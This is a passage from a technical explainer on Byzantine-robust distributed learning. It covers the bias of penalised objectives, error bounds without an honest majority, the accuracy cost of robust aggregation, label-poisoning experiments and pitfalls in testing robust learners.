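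The table supports compression more strongly than the penalty. Under attack, the projected method with full messages was about one percentage point more accurate than the geometric median on MNIST and slightly less accurate on Fashion-MNIST. Sending only a few blocks raised its accuracy by 2.5 points on MNIST and 4.4 on Fashion-MNIST. Choosing 16 blocks entirely at random gave 88.29% and 78.11%, almost the same as FRPG-CS. Dong warns that the attack may not be equally strong against every method, so it may be weaker when workers send only part of their vectors.

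Dong also implemented all ten competing methods and gave each method six candidate settings. None of the competing methods used bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing, the fixes designed for heterogeneous data. All the models were linear, and the theory covers only strongly convex losses, so the results provide little evidence about neural networks.

### Measuring the bias of the penalised objective

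If λ is below λ0, a server that perfectly minimises the penalised objective still misses the regular-worker optimum. Dong derives upper limits on this bias, called certificates. One of them applies to any server model x_0. Let H be the regular-worker objective including the regulariser, and μ_H the sum of the least curvatures of its terms. The distance from x_0 to the minimiser of H is at most

‖∇H(x_0)‖/μ_H

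and the excess of H at x_0 is at most ‖∇H(x_0)‖²/(2μ_H).

In the example with optima 0, 2, 4 and 10, the penalised optimum for λ = 1 is 3. The regular gradients there are 3, 1, −1 and −7, which add up to −4, and the four curvatures add up to 4. The certificate therefore bounds the distance to the regular optimum by 1 and the excess loss by 2. Both bounds are exact, because the regular optimum is 4 and the regular losses add up to 30 at 3 and 28 at 4.

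The certificates are much looser for real data. Dong computed both optima directly for λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, using five different divisions of each dataset:

| Data | Actual distance between the optima | Largest limit from the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, very uneven | 0.339 to 0.621 | 12.574 |
| MNIST, fairly even | 0.023 to 0.035 | 0.377 |
| Fashion-MNIST, very uneven | 0.531 to 0.945 | 37.980 |
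| Fashion-MNIST, fairly even | 0.027 to 0.050 | 1.198 |

For the uneven data, the largest limits are about 20 and 40 times the largest actual distances. This is partly because the certificate divides by the losses' guaranteed minimum curvature, which in these tests came only from small regularising terms.

The actual distances are more informative, showing that the bias grows more than tenfold when the workers' data become very uneven. In the uneven cases, λ0 was between 1.0 and 1.7 on MNIST and between 2.1 and 4.5 on Fashion-MNIST, well above the λ of 0.5. The settings Dong selected for the accuracy tests used the same λ, so the winning methods were optimising towards a noticeably biased target.

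A second certificate shows when the bias can be removed, based on how much of each regular worker's gradient at the regular optimum exceeds λ. If no part of any of these gradients does, the bias disappears as ρ shrinks to zero. Otherwise, reducing ρ generally isn't enough, and the designer has to raise λ, which also raises the Byzantine floor.

As with the excess loss, the server can't calculate either certificate during training, because it doesn't know which gradients are truthful.

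### What the error bound means without an honest majority

Dong states that the Byzantine error floor holds without an honest majority. For the penalties used here, and with μ_0 as the least curvature of the regulariser, the excess of the penalised objective is eventually at most

λ²f²/μ_0

This is finite for any f, which seems to contradict the rule that no useful guarantee is possible once half the workers may be Byzantine.

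The bound is finite because of the regulariser. Suppose two regular workers have a = 3, three Byzantine workers pull upwards, and λ is 1. The Byzantine workers pull with a total force of 3 and the regular workers can pull back with at most 2, so without a regulariser the model grows forever. With the regulariser 0.05x², whose curvature is 0.1, the growth stops at 10, where the regulariser's slope supplies the missing force of 1. The correct answer is about 2.86, so the attackers still cause a large error, but they can't push the model past 10.

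The bound also concerns a different target from the one-half argument. In that argument, two workers reported 3, two reported 5000, and either pair could be Byzantine. With the same λ and regulariser, the regular-worker optimum is about 2.86 if the first pair is regular and about 4,762 if the second pair is. Any answer is therefore more than 2,379 away from one of them. The two penalised optima are only about 2.86 and 20, because the cap stops the second pair from pulling the model any higher. An algorithm can therefore stay fairly close to both penalised optima while being thousands away from the regular-worker optimum. The bias accounts for the remaining distance, and Dong's bound on the distance to the regular-worker optimum includes it as a separate term with no fixed upper limit.

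Even for the penalised objective, a finite bound may guarantee very little. Consider a server that ignores all messages and returns the minimiser of its own regulariser, which is zero here, while each regular worker fits its own model around that. The n − f regular workers can pull with a total force of at most (n − f)λ, so strong convexity limits this server's excess to

λ²(n − f)²/(2μ_0)

With ten regular and eight Byzantine workers, Dong's floor is 64λ²/μ_0, which is higher than the limit of 50λ²/μ_0 for the server that learns nothing. The floor is no longer below that limit once Byzantine workers make up about 41% of the total.

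A slightly tighter calculation recovers the familiar limit of half the workers being Byzantine. If the server settles at a fixed model under a steady attack, the Byzantine workers' total pull is at most fλ, and the excess is at most λ²f²/(2μ_0). This equals the bound for the learn-nothing server exactly when f = n − f.

The floor can also be too high to be informative when most workers are regular. Dong's main tests used λ = 0.5, f = 2 and μ_0 = 0.1, which gives a floor of 10. In the runs with these settings that compared compression methods, the average final value of the penalised objective was never above 7.3. That objective can't be negative, so the average excess was also at most 7.3.

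## Testing a trained model against its objective

A proven error floor can be well above the error of an actual run, as Dong's was, so a designer also has to measure how trained models perform. The designer can compute the average regular loss L_R and its gradient only in a simulation where they know which workers are Byzantine, so they have to test the system before deployment, with data and attacks as close to the real ones as possible.

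### A test procedure

1. Write down the objective and the threat model: whose losses count and with what weights, how many workers may be Byzantine, and what those workers can see and send.
2. Divide the data among the workers at several levels of heterogeneity. Many researchers draw the division from a Dirichlet distribution, which has a parameter β. At β = 5 all workers have similar mixtures of classes, and at β = 0.01 each class sits almost entirely on one worker.
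3. Train a reference model by plain averaging over the regular workers alone.
4. Run the robust learner with no attack.
5. Run it again with the same settings under several attacks, at least one of them designed against this particular learner.
6. For every run, compute L_R, the length of its gradient and each regular worker's own loss, both on the training data and on data held back from training. Repeat with other random seeds and other choices of Byzantine workers.

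Accuracy under attack is hard to judge without comparing it to that of a reference model trained on the regular workers alone. A result of 80% is excellent if the reference reaches 81%, and poor if it reaches 98%. For a neural network, the reference also substitutes for the true minimum of L_R, which nobody can compute.

The robust rule causes any gap between the run without an attack and plain averaging on the same workers, and the attackers cause any further drop under attack. The runs with and without an attack need different references because the objective changes when a worker becomes Byzantine.

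In the running example, a tester can try every possible false report and confirm that the trimmed mean never ends with an excess above 0.5. With thousands of parameters, there are too many possible messages to try. The worst attack a tester finds then gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage, while a proof gives an upper bound.

### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, prove that protection against more Byzantine workers raises a rule's worst-case error when there are none. Write f̂ for the number of Byzantine workers the server prepares for, and f for the actual number. If f is zero, the robustness coefficient of any such rule is at least

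f̂/(n − f̂)

The earlier example with four reports of 0 and one of 8 shows where this comes from. A server that prepares for one Byzantine worker has to return 0, in case the 8 is false. If all five workers are regular, the true average is 1.6, which plain averaging would return exactly. The server's squared error is then 2.56 and the spread is 10.24, which gives a ratio of 1/4.

Yang and colleagues prove similar limits for gradient descent with robust rules, and their experiments agree with the theory. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extend the bound to any f up to f̂, where it becomes f̂/(n − f − f̂). They also show that Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing stays within a factor of 84 of it. For 100 workers, the smallest possible coefficients are:

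| Server prepares for | No Byzantine workers | 10 Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | No guarantee |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Preparing for 40 attackers instead of 10 makes the limit six times higher, even if nobody attacks. Preparing for too few is worse. If the server receives 0, 2, 4, 8000 and 8000 and trims one value from each end, one false report of 8000 remains and the average is about 2,669.

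The trimmed mean reaches the no-attack limit exactly. The coordinate-wise median doesn't require the operator to supply f̂, but its coefficient without an attack is 0.96 for 100 workers, as high as if the server had prepared for 49 attackers.

These are worst cases. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) show how large the harm can be in practice. They trained a small neural network on handwritten digits with ten workers. The tenth followed the protocol, but in some runs it replaced each label y with 9 − y. Besides the trimmed mean and centred clipping, they tested FABA, which repeatedly discards the message farthest from the average, and LFighter, which groups similar gradients and discards the groups that look poisoned. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

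| β | Tenth worker's labels | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Correct | 94.41 | 94.29 | 93.85 | 94.10 | 94.20 |
| 5 | All swapped | 94.15 | 93.71 | 93.82 | 94.23 | 94.37 |
| 0.1 | Correct | 94.07 | 91.34 | 92.51 | 94.04 | 91.70 |
| 0.1 | All swapped | 83.27 | 80.54 | 83.05 | 94.26 | 94.49 |
| 0.01 | Correct | 94.56 | 80.08 | 91.64 | 86.78 | 86.81 |
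| 0.01 | All swapped | 85.05 | 72.58 | 82.78 | 77.31 | 81.62 |

When the workers had similar data and correct labels, no robust rule reduced accuracy by more than 0.6 percentage points. When the data differed greatly between workers, the trimmed mean reduced accuracy by more than 14 points, although every label was correct and the rule removed only one value from each end.

However, Karimireddy and colleagues describe realistic cases in which common robust rules fail to converge even though all workers have identically distributed data and no worker attacks.

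### Why a weaker attacker can reverse the ranking

Plain averaging beat the trimmed mean at every combination of β and swapping rate that Peng and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the limited harm that swapped labels can do. In softmax regression, the gradient for one data point is never longer than twice the length of its input vector, whatever the label, so for given inputs, false labels alone can't make a worker's gradient arbitrarily large.

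Let A be the greatest distance of a poisoned worker's gradient from the average of the regular workers' gradients, ξ the greatest distance of a regular worker's gradient from that average, and δ the fraction of workers that are poisoned. For plain averaging, the squared gradient of L_R has a floor of order δ²A², because the poisoned workers have weight δ in the average. For a robust rule, the floor is of order ρ²ξ², where ρ is at least δ/(1 − 2δ) if fewer than a third of the workers are poisoned. This second floor depends on how much the regular workers disagree, and a milder attack does not lower it. When each worker holds a single class, A and ξ are of similar size, and plain averaging has the better bound.

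The running example shows the same reversal. The regular reports 0, 2, 4 and 6 average 3, and none is more than 3 away from that average. Suppose the false report can't be farther away either, so the worst the fifth worker can send is 6. Plain averaging gives 3.6, while the trimmed mean and the median both give 4. The trimmed mean has discarded the genuine 0 and has only three reports left, so the false one has more influence. With a false report of 8, all three methods give 4, and beyond 8 plain averaging is worse.

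The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. With all the tenth worker's labels swapped and β = 0.1, FABA and LFighter were about 11 points more accurate than plain averaging. Plain averaging beat every robust rule under full swapping only at β = 0.01. Even there, the swap lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points, compared with 7.5 for the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean had started 14 points lower, so most of its disadvantage came from the accuracy it loses to robustness even without an attack.

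Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that protection against Byzantine workers is not excessive when the real danger is bad data. They prove that for first-order algorithms the usual error floor of order (f/n)G²/μ remains even if the f workers only have poisoned data. Worker momentum with the trimmed mean reaches that order even against fully Byzantine workers, provided the loss is about equally curved in all directions.

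The two results are compatible. Farhadkhani and colleagues allow arbitrary poisoned data, so A is unbounded and plain averaging has no guarantee. In the theory of Peng and colleagues, the trimmed mean also matches the best possible order when δ is small. Its bound is only about 1.6 times that of plain averaging when a tenth of the workers are poisoned, but 25 times when four tenths are.

Plain averaging is therefore defensible when the operator trusts the workers' software, the task is classification with inputs of limited size, and the data differ greatly between workers. It isn't safe for regression, where a false label of 8000 can do as much harm as a false message. It also isn't defensible if even one worker can send arbitrary messages.

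### Testing on new data

The generalisation error is the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) proves that Byzantine workers can increase this error more than poisoned data can, even though both do similar damage to the training loss.

One study measures how much the trained model's loss on any data point can change when one regular worker's record changes. A model that depends heavily on single records is likely to have learned details peculiar to those records. The rule it examines averages the n − f gradients that vary least among themselves.

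A case with 15 workers, five of them Byzantine, shows what can go wrong. There is one parameter. Five regular workers always send the gradient 1 and the other five send −1, so the regular average is 0. The attack has two parts:

1. The Byzantine workers send 2. The ten gradients with the lowest variance are now the five 2s and the five 1s, so the rule discards every worker that sent −1 and returns 1.5. It does this in every round.
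2. The Byzantine workers also watch the regular messages. If one record on one regular worker is different, they send an enormous number instead. The rule then discards them and returns roughly 0.

A single record determines whether the model moves steadily in one direction or hardly moves at all. Workers with poisoned data can't copy this attack, because they must choose their data before training starts and can send only gradients computed correctly from that data.

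For convex losses, the extra sensitivity to one record is of order f/(n − f) under poisoning. Under Byzantine faults, it is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)) when at least a third of the workers are Byzantine. With 15 workers and ignoring constants, the poisoning and Byzantine expressions are 0.5 and 1 when five workers are faulty, and 0.9 and 2.6 when seven are.

Boudou and colleagues checked this numerically with 15 workers, one record per worker and one to seven attackers. The Byzantine attack always produced a larger generalisation error than the worst poisoning attack, even with fewer than five attackers, where the theory doesn't determine how large the gap must be. They used data constructed for the proof, so the experiment shows that bad cases exist but not how often they occur.

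They propose using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a worker show that it computed its update from a dataset it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. This would limit a Byzantine worker to poisoning its data, so the server would still need a learner that tolerates poisoning.

*Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (Ye, Sun and Ling, 2025) studies workers that communicate without a server. In its bound, the part of the generalisation error caused by Byzantine workers depends on how much the data differ between workers, and it doesn't shrink as the workers collect more records. In the experiments, the generalisation error was also larger under attack, and usually larger when the data differed more.

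The bound is probably too pessimistic for large datasets. With enough records and a model of fixed size, the training loss is close to the loss on new data for every reasonable choice of parameters, so the two stay close whichever of these parameters the attackers steer towards. Held-back data from each regular worker gives a direct estimate of the loss on new data, which is why the test procedure includes both losses.

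### How a test can mislead

**The test set may contain classes that no regular worker holds.** In the most uneven division that Peng and colleagues use, each of the ten workers, including the poisoned one, holds a different digit. The regular-worker objective covers nine digits but the test set has all ten, so a model that minimises the objective might score only about 90%.

The mismatch can also favour one method over another. At β = 0.01, with only a fifth of the tenth worker's labels swapped, plain averaging still reached 94.41%, probably partly because it learned the tenth worker's digits from that worker's mostly correct labels. Learning those digits may be useful, but it isn't part of the stated objective. A tester should match the test data to the regular workers' data and report any missing classes separately.

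**A good average can conceal poor results for some workers.** When a false report of 8 moves the model from 3 to 4, the average regular loss rises by only 0.5, but the loss of the worker with a = 0 rises from 4.5 to 8. An average accuracy of 93% could mean that 95 hospitals have 97% and five have 20%. The construction with 15 workers is more extreme, since the rule discards half of the regular workers in every round. A tester should therefore report results for the worst-served workers as well as the average, and compare each worker's result with that of a model trained on its own data.

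**The attack may be too weak to support the claim.** At β = 5, swapping all the tenth worker's labels lowered plain averaging's score by less than 0.3 points, so surviving this attack is little evidence that a rule is robust. Running each attack against plain averaging first would show whether it is too weak.

An attack that defeats plain averaging can still fail against a better defence. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) introduces an attack called Trapsetter that lowered accuracy by a further 8–10% compared with the best earlier attacks. The paper warns against treating existing defences as secure.

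**The tester may use knowledge that an operator won't have.** Simulations often give the trimmed mean the exact number of Byzantine workers, f. Researchers have also chosen λ separately for each attack, tuned momentum on the final result, or reported the best accuracy reached at any point in a run. A fairer test fixes every setting in advance, including the stopping time and the operator's estimate f̂, then varies f from zero to slightly above f̂. Results above f̂ show how badly the system fails when the estimate is too low.

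### Evidence from deployed systems and large models

There is little evidence on how close deployed systems come to the regular-worker optimum. The recent experiments by Ruan, Toso, Dong, Ye and their colleagues simulate the attackers, and most use small image datasets such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), by Shejwalkar and colleagues, examines poisoning under production conditions and is the closest thing to evidence from production. As Peng and colleagues summarise it, plain averaging held up well, but fewer than 0.1% of the workers were poisoned. That share is plausible for an app on millions of phones, but in a group of 20 hospitals with one machine each, a single compromised machine is 5% of the workers.

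Some experiments reach a realistic number of participants. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) tests a method with no central server on four datasets and in networks of up to one million parties. Small committees compute an approximate median by counting, under encryption, how many values lie below a threshold, then halving the search interval. A Byzantine party can change each count by at most one. The method tolerates up to a quarter of the parties being Byzantine, and it cuts the heaviest communication load on any party by a factor of almost 1,000 compared with its closest rival. These results show that a robust rule can be practical at that scale, but they come from experiments, not a system in use.

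The open training run behind *Covenant-72B*, a large model, can't show how much Byzantine participants harmed the result, because an open run has no list of regular workers and no identical run without attackers for comparison. Deutsche Telekom's description of its hospital service can't replace a test with known attackers either.

An operator, such as the group of hospitals, could get better evidence by running a pilot in which it makes some of its own machines attack, then comparing the result with a second run that leaves those machines out. Other machines might still be faulty without anyone knowing, but the pilot would measure the damage from the planted attacks on real data, at the system's real size.
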